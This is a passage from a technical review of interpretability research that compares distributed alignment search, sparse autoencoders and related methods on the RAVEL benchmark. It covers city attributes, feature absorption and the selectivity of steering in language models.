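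Their benchmark, RippleEdits, uses a hand-written list D_r of the relations that depend on each relation r. The list for "mother", for example, includes siblings, aunts and uncles. After an edit to r, the model should give new answers about the relations in D_r and its old answers about all other relations. Cohen and colleagues derive the new answers with logical rules. RAVEL in effect uses an empty list for every attribute, so editing one attribute should leave the model's answers about the others unchanged.

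Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, write RAVEL's rule as a formula for the answer a swap should produce:

τ = γ q(s) + (1 − γ) q(b)

Here q(s) and q(b) are the model's probabilities for the possible answers for the source and the base. The switch γ is 1 if the base prompt asks about the swapped attribute and 0 if it doesn't. Their framework also accepts a table of expected answers in place of the switch. With such a table, a researcher could require the continent to change with the country and the latitude to stay the same.

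The two benchmarks serve different purposes. Someone correcting a model's knowledge wants consistent answers, so the model shouldn't place Paris in both Japan and Europe. An interpretability researcher wants to know how the model stores the facts, and an impossible combination like this can be informative. Mueller and colleagues state the underlying hypothesis as a causal model with separate variables for country, continent and language, another variable for which attribute the prompt asks about, and an output that retrieves the matching value. None of the three attributes depends on another, so changing the country must not change the continent.

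If the language model works out the continent from the country, RAVEL penalises even a perfect country feature, because swapping it also changes the continent. In the DAS results for cities, swapping the continent feature left the other attributes unchanged 67 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the country feature. We would expect this gap if other attributes depended more on the country than on the continent, but it could also arise because a continent feature carries less information about the source city.

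Pairs of cities within one country could help decide between these explanations. For example, the base could be Montreal and the source Toronto. Both are in Canada, so a feature that carries only the country has the same value for both, and swapping it should change nothing. If "French" becomes "English", the feature also carries the language. If the language stays French when the source is Toronto but changes when the source is Tokyo, later layers probably compute the language from the country. Pairs in the same country but on different continents are harder to find, though Russia has cities in both Europe and Asia.

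A change in a related answer is weak evidence that the model derived one fact from another. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) argues that such side effects come mainly from correlations in the space of the model's internal representations. Cohen and colleagues' results also suggest that editing often changes the wrong facts. They tested three editing methods on GPT-2, counting only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Depending on the method, the edited model gave correct answers for 27 to 39 percent of the logically implied facts and 34 to 39 percent of the facts that should have stayed the same.

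Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than ROME, a method that edits the weights of MLP blocks. For edits about popular entities, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave the right answer on 57 percent of the implied facts with the prompt and 22 percent with ROME. On facts that should have stayed the same, its accuracy was 78 percent with the prompt and 21 percent with ROME. Changing the implied facts and preserving the others are therefore compatible, at least when the model reads the new fact as text.

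### Method failure or a fact about the model

Huang and colleagues do not assume that 100 percent is achievable, and the benchmark contains no independent record of how the model stores the attributes. But when one method fails and another succeeds on the same attributes, the method caused the failure. For example, ordinary DAS changed the time zone along with almost everything else, but the results from multi-task DAS showed that this was avoidable.

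When every method fails to separate two attributes, the model itself is a more plausible cause, but the five failures on country and language are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because all five methods look for a set of neurons or a linear subspace at one token and one layer. If the model separated the two attributes non-linearly or at different tokens, all five would miss it. The difficulty is not unique to Llama 2. When Mueller and colleagues applied DAS to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 83 percent for continent at its best layer, but only 64 percent for country and 70 percent for language.

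The verb results are stronger evidence of a limit that no better method would remove. On unseen verbs, the DAS feature for past tense had a Cause score of 92.0 and an Isolation score of 11.9, close to an ideal full swap. The multi-task feature scored 1.2 and 88.4, close to doing nothing. The model probably doesn't store a regular verb's past tense separately. It can produce both "kicked" and "kicks" from the verb "kick", so swapping whatever identifies the verb changes every form. If so, the feature RAVEL tests for doesn't exist, and the two training objectives fail to find it in different ways.

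A feature can also get a middling score because it works on one group of inputs but not on another. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for such groups. They connect two inputs if swaps in both directions give the expected answers, then search for a large group in which at least 98 percent of the pairs are connected.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small model trained to compute "(o₁ and o₂) or o₃", where each o is true or false. A feature that supposedly carried the final answer gave the expected result in about 78 percent of swaps. The inputs on which it worked were mostly ones where "o₁ and o₂" was false, which made the final answer the same as o₃. The feature tracked o₃, and the 78 percent reflected how often swapping o₃ gave the same result as swapping the final answer. They also apply the method to factual recall, using RAVEL.

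Something similar could happen with cities. A feature that carries a city's language would look like a country feature in tests with Paris, Tokyo and Rome, because the model could infer the country from the language. It would fail for Montreal and Mexico City. The average score would depend on how many cities like these were in the test set. Grouping the failures would show that the feature carries language rather than country.

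Testing only the last token of an entity's name also limits the results. Huang and colleagues describe this as a simplification for establishing baselines, and note that an attribute may be spread over several tokens or layers. A method could therefore get a low score because the researcher applied it to the wrong tokens or layers.

Sun and colleagues report that HyperDAS, which chooses the tokens automatically, had an average Disentangle score of 84.7 on Llama 3 8B, compared with 76.0 for multi-task DAS at the last token. But the choice of token may explain little of the improvement on cities. The version that treated both texts alike, and so mostly chose the last token of the city's name, still scored 83.9 on cities, compared with 66.9 for multi-task DAS. HyperDAS also adapts its subspace to each pair of texts, which probably matters more for cities.

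The choice of token matters more in the late layers. At layer 29 of 32, HyperDAS still took information from the entity's name in the source text, but it often inserted it at other tokens in the base text, including the punctuation of data records. The model may have moved the relevant information out of the name by then. If so, swapping a feature at the name's last token would come too late to change any answer, and the Isolation score would be high even for a feature that mixed all six attributes.

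## Do sparse autoencoders and newer methods separate related attributes better?

In the original RAVEL results, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored 48.6 percent on unseen entities, about the same as doing nothing. Researchers have since built better SAEs and found better ways to select features from them. Scores have risen, but SAEs still separate a city's country, continent and language less well than subspaces trained with DAS to separate them. Two newer approaches, one using non-linear featurizers and the other dividing activation space into regions, match or exceed DAS on some attributes.

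### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE learns its features from activations alone, without labels such as "country" or "brand". Researchers run the language model on ordinary text and record its activations at one layer. In the standard design, the SAE turns each activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and then turns that list back into an approximation of h:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

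Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature and has length 1. The list f is much longer than h, but most of its entries should be zero. Training minimises

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the feature strengths, which favours using few features for each activation, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Later designs change how the SAE achieves sparsity. A top-k SAE keeps only the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct the activation several times, first with a small group of features and then with larger groups that include the first. This encourages general concepts to appear in the first group and specific ones among the features added later.

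None of these losses directly rewards a feature for changing one attribute without changing the others. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce such features anyway.

### Selecting features with a mask

An SAE produces thousands of unlabelled features, so a RAVEL-style test first has to select the ones that carry, say, the country. Huang and colleagues selected them with a linear probe. Later tests mostly train a mask with DBM, but over the SAE's features instead of the model's neurons. In a swap from Tokyo into Paris, this gives a list f_new that mixes the two cities' feature strengths, and the decoder turns it back into an activation:

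h_new = W_d f_new + b_d

*SAEBench* trains each mask on 7,000 swaps. The answer should change in half of them and stay the same in the other half. The features are therefore selected with supervision, although they were learned without it.

Reconstruction error makes the result harder to interpret, because h_new comes from the decoder and lacks whatever the SAE failed to capture. Suppose the model's country reading is 1.6 for Paris and −1.6 for Tokyo, but the reconstructions give only 1.2 and −1.2. Swapping every country feature moves Paris's country reading to −1.2. If the language reading shrinks in the same way, it falls from 1.6 to 1.2 even though the swap changed no language features. A wrong answer about language might then come from poor reconstruction rather than from a feature that mixes the two attributes.

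After the swap, a researcher could add back the missing part of the Paris activation, h − ĥ. This would restore the language reading to 1.6, but it would also return 0.4 of the Paris country reading, so the country reading would move only to −0.8. *SAEBench* leaves the missing part out of its RAVEL test because adding it back often lowered the Disentangle score by about 2 percentage points.

### Splitting, absorption and mixing

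Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE uses two or more features for something that a smaller SAE represents with one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives an example from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Using two SAE features instead of one markedly improved a probe for words beginning with "L" but hardly helped one for "N". Such a concept could naturally split into capital and lowercase letters, an example that Chanin (2026) uses in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* for concepts that combine several features. A mask can select both features, so splitting need not harm a swap, but someone who inspects only one of them will miss part of the concept.

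Feature absorption is a greater problem for linked concepts because it affects pairs in which one concept entails the other. *SAEBench* gives India and Asia as an example. Suppose the model represents "in Asia" and "in India" along perpendicular directions a and b of length 1, so the activation for Mumbai contains a + b. An SAE with a separate feature for each direction represents this with two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single feature along a + b would have a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Both options reconstruct a + b perfectly, so training favours the single feature because its penalty is lower. The Asia feature is then active for Tokyo and Bangkok but not for Mumbai.

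Suppose a researcher wants to copy the continent from Mumbai to Paris. The Asia feature is inactive for both cities, so swapping it does nothing. Swapping the India feature copies the continent but also the country. No mask can copy the continent alone in this case, even though the model represents continent and country completely separately.

Absorption can also be irregular. According to *SAEBench*, a feature for words beginning with "S" might be active on 95 percent of them and inactive on an arbitrary 5 percent. *A is for Absorption* reports that wider and sparser SAEs absorb more. A Matryoshka SAE should absorb less, because its first group of features has to reconstruct the input without the others. If that group has a feature for Asia but none for India, the Asia feature must also be active for Mumbai.

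An SAE can also mix correlated concepts when it has fewer features than the model has concepts. In the earlier set of 1,000 texts, 450 concern both company and brand, 50 only the company, 50 only the brand and 450 neither. Suppose each concept adds a vector of length 1 to the activation, the two vectors are perpendicular, and the SAE has room for only one feature. A pure company feature leaves out the brand in 500 texts, so its total squared error is 500. A feature halfway between the two directions reconstructs the 450 texts about both perfectly and has a squared error of 0.5 on each of the 100 texts about only one, for a total of 50. The mixed feature has a tenth of the error, but it can't be used to change the company alone.

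### Synthetic data with known features

In a real language model, nobody knows the true features, so it's hard to tell whether an SAE has mixed two concepts or the model has. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features form hierarchies in which a feature can be active only if its parent is, as with India and Asia. The generator also adds weaker correlations between features. About 34 features are active at a time.

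They trained five SAE designs on 200 million of these activations. Each SAE had 4,096 features, deliberately fewer than the true number, because SAEs for language models probably have too few as well. They then matched each SAE feature to its closest true feature and checked whether the two were active on the same inputs. The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 score of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974. The probes had the advantage of labels, but their success means a simple linear method could extract the information from the activations.

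When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, the SAEs explained more of the variance in the activations, but their F1 scores fell slightly. They attribute this to the SAEs mixing correlated features, as in the company and brand example. The drop in F1 was small, so correlation alone does not explain most of the errors.

Good reconstruction also didn't reliably indicate good features. The matching pursuit SAE selects features one at a time and subtracts each from the activation before selecting the next. It reconstructed activations best of the five designs but recovered the true features poorly. Packing the true features into fewer dimensions improved its reconstruction but worsened the features it learned.

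Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that current SAEs would have trouble even if every concept in a language model were a straight direction. A failed SAE swap is therefore weaker evidence that the model itself merges two concepts. They acknowledge that real activations may have structure that their generated activations lack, and that no one knows how strong the correlations should be.

### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

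In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger tested four public SAEs on two attributes, one of which entails the other. Because GPT-2 small is weak at geography, they put five solved examples in each prompt and used only cities with single-token names. The 40 cities gave 1,600 swaps for each attribute, and the training and test swaps used the same cities.

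OpenAI's SAE was a top-k SAE and Bloom's had the standard design. The two from Apollo Research were end-to-end SAEs, whose training also penalises changes to the model's output. For one of them, training also penalised changes to activations in later layers. The table gives Disentangle scores for the country feature. It also gives the share of its knowledge about the cities that the model kept when a reconstruction replaced the original activation without any swap. All figures are percentages.

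| Features | Disentangle, layer 1 | Disentangle, layer 5 | Knowledge kept, layer 1 | Knowledge kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 94 | 100 | 100 |
| Neurons | 71 | 73 | 100 | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 70 | 95 | 88 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 64 | 56 | 77 |
| Apollo SAE, output penalty | 54 | 44 | 67 | 83 |
| Apollo SAE, output and later layers | 59 | 44 | 1 | 84 |

The scores for continent features were similar. Only the OpenAI SAE did about as well as neurons, and no SAE came near DAS. Reconstruction error explains part of the gap, since the Bloom SAE at layer 1 lost almost half of the model's knowledge before any swap. The 1 percent in the last row is still puzzling, because the model gave the expected country after 86 percent of swaps with the same SAE at the same layer, and those swaps also passed through the decoder.

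The neuron baseline is weaker than its score suggests. At layer 1, the country mask swapped 89 percent of the neurons, and the model gave the intended country 96 percent of the time but kept the original continent only 46 percent of the time. The continent mask swapped 12 percent of the neurons, which preserved the country 97 percent of the time and produced the intended continent 48 percent of the time. Swapping every neuron to change the country and none to change the continent would give about the same results if nearly half of the city pairs shared a continent. The OpenAI SAE had almost the same pattern of accuracies, so a score of 73 here may reflect hardly any separation between the two attributes.

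DAS produced the expected answers to both questions more than 90 percent of the time. Chaudhary and Geiger infer that GPT-2 small has separate linear subspaces for country and continent, and that an SAE whose features spanned those subspaces could do as well. The four SAEs they tested evidently lacked such features.

### More than 200 SAEs on Gemma and Pythia

*SAEBench* is a much larger comparison of more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia 160M. One of its eight measures is RAVEL, which here covers the country, continent and language of cities, and the birth country, prize field and gender of Nobel laureates.

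Matryoshka SAEs had the best RAVEL scores in the usual range of about 40 to 200 active features at a time. They also did best on absorption, although their reconstruction was slightly worse than some other designs'. Larger dictionaries increased absorption in most designs, but only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs.

RAVEL scores also improved when more features were active, even above 400. *SAEBench* suggests this is because greater sparsity forces an SAE to combine several concepts in each active feature. If so, sparsity can merge the concepts it is supposed to separate, as in the example of India and Asia.

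For comparison, multi-task DAS combined with a mask scored 87 percent. Chanin later ran the same RAVEL test five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 features. The SAE averaged 70.6 percent on Disentangle and 67.6 percent on Cause, which implies an average of 73.6 percent on Isolation.

The Disentangle score had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across runs, compared with 1.9 points for the Cause score. When the Cause score rose from one run to another, the Isolation score must therefore have fallen by about as much. Masks trained with different random seeds apparently strike different balances between changing the target attribute and leaving related attributes unchanged. A researcher who cares about only the Cause score or only the Isolation score would need several runs.

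Chanin also compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, training each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 measures, including the Disentangle score, reliably distinguished the four versions. The version with the best Cause score was different for each seed.

*SAEBench* also tests spurious correlation removal, but this test looks less reliable. It starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for instance, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The researcher deletes the SAE features most associated with gender and checks whether the classifier then identifies professions better. In Chanin's synthetic version of this test, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The RAVEL result is therefore better evidence for Matryoshka SAEs than their high scores on this test. However, Chanin could not check RAVEL against known features,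 because RAVEL requires a real language model to answer the questions.

### DAS, non-linear featurizers and regions

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues lets researchers compare SAEs with other methods on the same swaps. Its RAVEL task covers the country, continent and language of cities. Half of the questions are about the attribute that the swap should change, and half are about one that should stay the same. The score is the share of swaps that produce the expected answer. Mueller and colleagues used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and trained masks over SAE features, neurons and principal components. They tried two token positions, the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt.

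*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a later public competition based on MIB. Only one team entered methods for this kind of task, and both methods extended DAS. One passed the features through the tanh function, which maps every value to between −1 and 1. The other added a small neural network during training. The team's RAVEL entries covered only Llama.

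Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, took a different approach, a mixture of factor analyzers (MFA). It divides activation space into as many as 32,000 regions and describes an activation in region k as

h = μ_k + W_k z + noise

Here μ_k is the centre of the region, the ten columns of W_k are the main directions in which activations vary around that centre, and z gives the activation's position along them. For example, one region might contain activations about films, with directions that distinguish genres. Like an SAE, MFA learns without concept labels, but it has a different set of directions in each region, while an SAE uses the same directions everywhere. To test MFA on RAVEL, Shafran and colleagues trained a mask over the centres and directions.

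The table shows each method's score at its best layer, in percent.

| Method | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-state patching | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Principal components with mask | 70 | 53 | 56 | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| SAE with mask | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Neurons with mask | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
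| MFA with mask | 86 | 60 | 64 | 82 | 63 | 67 |
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with small network | – | – | – | 89 | 78 | 79 |
| DAS with tanh | – | – | – | 89 | 79 | 79 |

The SAEs were no better than neurons overall. On Gemma they were 1 point ahead for continent and language but 9 points behind for country, and on Llama they were behind on all three attributes. For country on Gemma, the SAE scored slightly below whole-state patching. Mueller and colleagues point out that DAS's success is unsurprising, because it was their only method that used labels to construct the features as well as to select them.

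The tanh version of DAS raised the Llama scores by 6 points for continent, 15 for country and 9 for language. The small network gave no further improvement, although it can learn more complicated mappings. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough featurizer could learn a concept itself instead of finding it in the model, so a higher score from a non-linear method needs further checks. They kept MIB's leaderboard open to new entries after the competition.

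Shafran and colleagues report that MFA beat the SAE on all six tests. It roughly matched DAS on continent, scoring 1.5 points higher on Gemma and 0.5 higher on Llama. It trailed DAS on country and language, by 6 to 8 points on Gemma but less than 2 on Llama. When the researchers restricted the mask to region centres, the Gemma scores hardly changed. Gemma thus seems to encode these attributes mostly through which region a city's activation occupies. A region of French cities would encode both France and French, which might be one reason country and language remain harder to separate than continent.

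The comparison may favour MFA somewhat. Shafran and colleagues scored MFA on the benchmark's validation data and took the other methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues. They also report training MFA on the benchmark's training data. If that included fitting MFA's regions to texts about cities, MFA had an advantage over SAEs trained on general text.

### Scores from different tests

Sparse autoencoders scored 48.6 percent in the original RAVEL results and about 70 percent in *SAEBench*'s version of the test, but changes to the test could explain much of the difference.

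| Test | Model | Attributes | Selection of SAE features | SAE score | DAS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Llama 2 7B | 23, for five entity types | Linear probe | 49 | 60 |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | GPT-2 small | Country, continent | Mask | 39–73 | 94–96 |
| *SAEBench* | Gemma 2 2B | Six, for cities and laureates | Multi-task mask | 71 (one SAE) | 87 |
| MIB | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B | Continent, country, language | Mask | 56–72 | 64–85 |

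The original test included verbs and their past tenses, which may not have separate features, while *SAEBench* left verbs out. Chaudhary and Geiger tested on cities that also appeared in training, but the 49 percent in the first row is for unseen entities. The DAS column also combines different methods. RAVEL's 60 percent is for multi-task DAS, and the 87 percent in *SAEBench* is for multi-task DAS with a mask, which was trained for ten passes through the data instead of two.

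The gap between DAS and the SAEs within each test is more informative than the scores. DAS led by about 11 points in the original RAVEL test, at least 21 in the test on GPT-2 small, 16 in *SAEBench* and 7 to 13 in MIB. Better SAEs and trained masks have not closed the gap.

Like the original RAVEL averages, none of these overall scores shows how well an SAE separates country from language in particular.

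### Finding concepts that nobody has labelled

The main defence of SAEs is that they are meant for discovering concepts, which these tests don't measure. To train DAS, a researcher must already know which concept to look for and have questions and answers about it. An SAE instead produces a list of candidate features, which may include concepts that nobody thought to test. *SAEBench* also notes that its own supervised measures examine only a small fraction of an SAE's features, because few concepts have reliable labels.

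Some evidence supports this defence. In one *SAEBench* test, a language model describes a feature based on texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate it. These predictions were more accurate for Gemma Scope features than for neurons or principal components. But SAEs trained on a Pythia model with random weights scored only slightly lower than those trained on the finished model. A feature can therefore be easy to describe without corresponding to anything the model has learned.

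The failures described above also affect discovery. Someone who finds a feature labelled "Asia" may not notice that it does not activate for Indian cities. The set of features an SAE finds can also change from one training run to another. Chanin cites work by Paulo and Belrose in which SAEs trained from different random seeds shared only about 30 percent of their features.

MFA is an alternative here too, since it also needs no labels to find its regions. Shafran and colleagues broke down 50 activations with each method and measured how much of each breakdown was made up of parts with an understandable connection to the text. The average was 96 percent for MFA and 29 percent for SAEs. However, the procedures differed. A language model judged existing descriptions of the SAE features, while people assessed the positions within MFA's regions by comparing an activation's neighbours with more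 distant examples.

A researcher could also use an SAE to find a candidate and a supervised method to test it. For example, an SAE feature might be active both on stories about Nike's earnings and on stories about Converse's, which would suggest that the model represents the company separately from the Nike brand. The researcher could then write questions about headquarters and slogans, train a company subspace with DAS, and compare the effects of swapping the subspace and swapping the SAE feature. If only the DAS swap changed the model's answer about the headquarters without changing its answer about the slogan, the SAE would have helped find the concept but not isolated it.

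## Does a feature that detects one concept also control only that concept?

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller and colleagues tested SAE features on sentences whose concepts they controlled. Most features detected only one concept, but steering with a single feature (pushing the activation along that feature's direction) usually changed several. So if a feature is active on texts about a company and inactive on texts about its brand, strengthening it might still change both concepts.

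### Sentences with four known concepts

The researchers wrote a grammar that generates English sentences at random and labels each one for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

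The training set included extra positive science sentences, added to create a correlation between positive sentiment and science. The test sentences had no such correlation, so a feature that mixed the two concepts would do worse on them.

Mueller and colleagues trained four kinds of autoencoder on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. The four were standard (ReLU) SAEs, top-k SAEs, an SAE called SpADE that makes weaker assumptions about how a model arranges concepts, and a sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), which learns from differences between pairs of activations. For comparison, the team also used public SAEs trained on large amounts of natural text, and linear probes for every value of every concept.

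### How well features detect concepts

The first measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (1/n) Σ_j ρ(f_j, z_j)

The researchers treated each value, such as "past tense", as a separate yes/no concept. For each of the n concepts z_j, they found the feature f_j that correlated with it most strongly on the training sentences, and ρ is the correlation between the two on the test sentences. An MCC of 1 means every concept has one feature that tracks it perfectly.

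A low MCC can arise because one feature responds to several concepts, or because several features share one concept. To distinguish these cases, the researchers trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the features. They recorded R_ij, the importance of feature i for predicting concept j, and computed

D_i = 1 − H(row i of R)

C_j = 1 − H(column j of R)

Here H is the entropy of the importances, scaled so that it is 0 when one concept or feature has all the importance and 1 when the importance is spread evenly. Disentanglement, D, is high when a feature helps to predict only one concept. With four concepts, a feature that is equally important for voice and tense and irrelevant to the other two has a D of 0.5. Completeness, C, is high when a single feature is enough to predict a concept. Informativeness is how accurately a classifier can predict a concept from all the features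 together, and explicitness is high when a simple classifier is enough.

All the SAE designs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but low on completeness. Most features were therefore sensitive to one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, which is the feature splitting described earlier. For most designs, probe accuracy began to level off once the probe could use about ten features. For the standard SAE, it was still improving at 50.

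Ordinary probes' MCC scores did not start to fall until the correlation in the training sentences passed 0.5, and they were the highest of any method until it reached 0.9. The SSAE's score stayed about level throughout.

Based on these results, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. They thought any failure would occur because one feature out of ten was too weak to change its concept.

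### Steering one feature changes several concepts

For each concept value, they took the feature with the highest correlation and set it to five times its maximum activation. They also added back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct, so that only the steering could change the result. A separate probe on the model's final layer then estimated how the log-odds of every concept value had changed. (The log-odds of an outcome with probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).)

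Let S_ij be the change in concept j when the researcher steers the feature for concept i. The two steering measures are

Selectivity(i) = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ij|

Independence(i) = |S_ii| / Σ_j |S_ji|

Selectivity divides a feature's effect on its own concept by the sum of its effects on other concepts. Independence divides that same effect by the sum of the effects that other features have on the concept. Both sums leave out other values of the same concept, because a sentence that becomes more positive must become less negative. A score of 1 means the intended change is as large as all the unintended ones together, and scores have no upper limit.

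An invented example with three features shows the difference:

| Feature steered | Change in science | Change in positive | Change in past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +2.0 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Positive | +0.8 | +2.4 | +0.6 |
| Past tense | +0.2 | −0.5 | +1.4 |
| Science and positive together | +2.8 | +3.9 | −0.4 |

The science feature has a selectivity of 2.0/(1.5 + 1.0), or 0.8, because its side effects add up to more than its intended effect. But the science concept has an independence of 2.0/(0.8 + 0.2), or 2.0, because the other features together affect it half as much as the science feature does.

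The real averages were mostly lower than these. In the table, ρ is the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training sentences.

| SAE | ρ | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Standard | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
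| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Steering generally raised the intended concept, so a weak effect on it was not the main problem. A selectivity of 0.25 means the unintended changes added up to four times the intended one. That total covers seven to nine concept values, so a typical unrelated value changed about half as much as the target. At a selectivity of 0.84, it changed about 15 percent as much. Adding more concepts to the dataset would lower the scores even if each side effect stayed the same size, so these scores are not comparable with those from other datasets.

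Some features did much better than average. The most selective one, from an SSAE on Pythia, scored 1.29.

Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered the average selectivity in only two of the six cases, so correlation in the SAE's training data explains little of the problem. The language model had already learned from its own training text, and its later layers may link the concepts regardless of what the SAE learned. Full correlation did have a visible effect. When the researchers steered Gemma towards science after the words "Once upon a time", it wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on fully correlated sentences, it wrote about a brave girl with a heart condition, adding the positive word "brave" to the scientific topic.

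This evidence has several limits. The sentences were generated from a grammar and are much less varied than ordinary text, each of the four concepts has only a few fixed values, and both models are far smaller than those in wide use in 2026. The researchers also steered one feature at a time, although most concepts needed about ten, and the scores depend on a probe applied to the final layer. On ordinary sentences, that probe was accurate for its own concept and at chance for the others. However, activations pushed to five times a feature's usual maximum may be unlike any they had tested the probe on.

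### Effects can add exactly and still overlap

One possible explanation for side effects is that features interfere with each other, so that changing one alters what another does. To check, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately and then together. If the features don't interact, then for any concept

change with both = change with the first + change with the second

This held almost perfectly. The R² between the predicted and actual changes, which is 1 for a perfect prediction, was between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE, model and correlation in their results. The combined effects in the last row of the invented table are also exact sums, although the science feature still changes sentiment and tense.

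The result is less surprising if the model computes positive sentiment from the activation h as a dot product w · h. Adding vectors u and v to h then changes the value by w · u + w · v, so their effects add whatever the angle between them, even if they are identical. Additivity therefore tests whether the rest of the model responds linearly. Selectivity requires w · u to be close to zero for the w of every concept except the one u is meant to control.

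For the SSAEs, the effects may add by construction, because the researchers trained both the SSAEs and the evaluation probe on the final layer, and the probe is linear. They trained the other SAEs on a middle layer, with several non-linear layers after it, so the effects of those SAEs could have failed to add.

Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing two features or circuits do not interact does not establish that they are independent. The only way to find out is to intervene and see what happens to the other concepts. They also suggest that methods that force features to be orthogonal may not recover independent mechanisms.

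Additivity is still useful because it makes side effects predictable. Suppose the effects in the invented table also grow in proportion to steering strength. A researcher could then steer science at 1.09 times its original strength, positive at −0.48 times and past tense at 0.99 times. This would change science by 2.0 and leave the other two concepts unchanged, but it would cancel only the side effects that someone had measured.

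### Features that detect and features that control

Another explanation is that the researchers chose the wrong features. They picked the feature that correlated best with a concept in the input, but a different feature may determine whether the concept appears in the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) calls the first kind input features and the second kind output features.

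To tell them apart, they first project a feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it most favours. The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list. For the output score, they strengthen the feature after the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure the rise in

(1 − r/V) p

where p is the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r is its rank among all tokens, and V is the size of the vocabulary.

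Among 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input features tended to be in the first half of the layers, and output features were mostly in the last third. One input feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying an output feature in layer 22 produced coherent sentences about hair, although the feature's input score was zero.

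Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores improved SAE steering two to three times over the scores that the creators of AxBench, a steering benchmark, had published. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, the gain was smaller. The same filter raised the score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. The score combines the presence of the concept with fluency and instruction following, so it does not measure selectivity. Shi and colleagues point out in their survey that an intervention can have a substantial effect on its target without anyone having measured what else it changes.

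The gap between detection and control isn't specific to SAEs. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the mean activations with and without the concept, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each group. A large λ gives the plain mean difference. A small λ gives a direction that avoids dimensions in which activations vary for other reasons. For example, suppose the concept changes two dimensions equally, so that Δμ = (1, 1), but the variance within each group is 1 in the first dimension and 9 in the second. With λ = 0, the direction is proportional to (1, 0.11). This is the best direction for a probe because it largely ignores the noisy dimension. But pushing an activation along it leaves out most of the change that the concept normally makes in the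 second dimension.

They tested three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and scaled each push so that every direction disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the two were about equally effective. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the mean difference as the best probe directions were.

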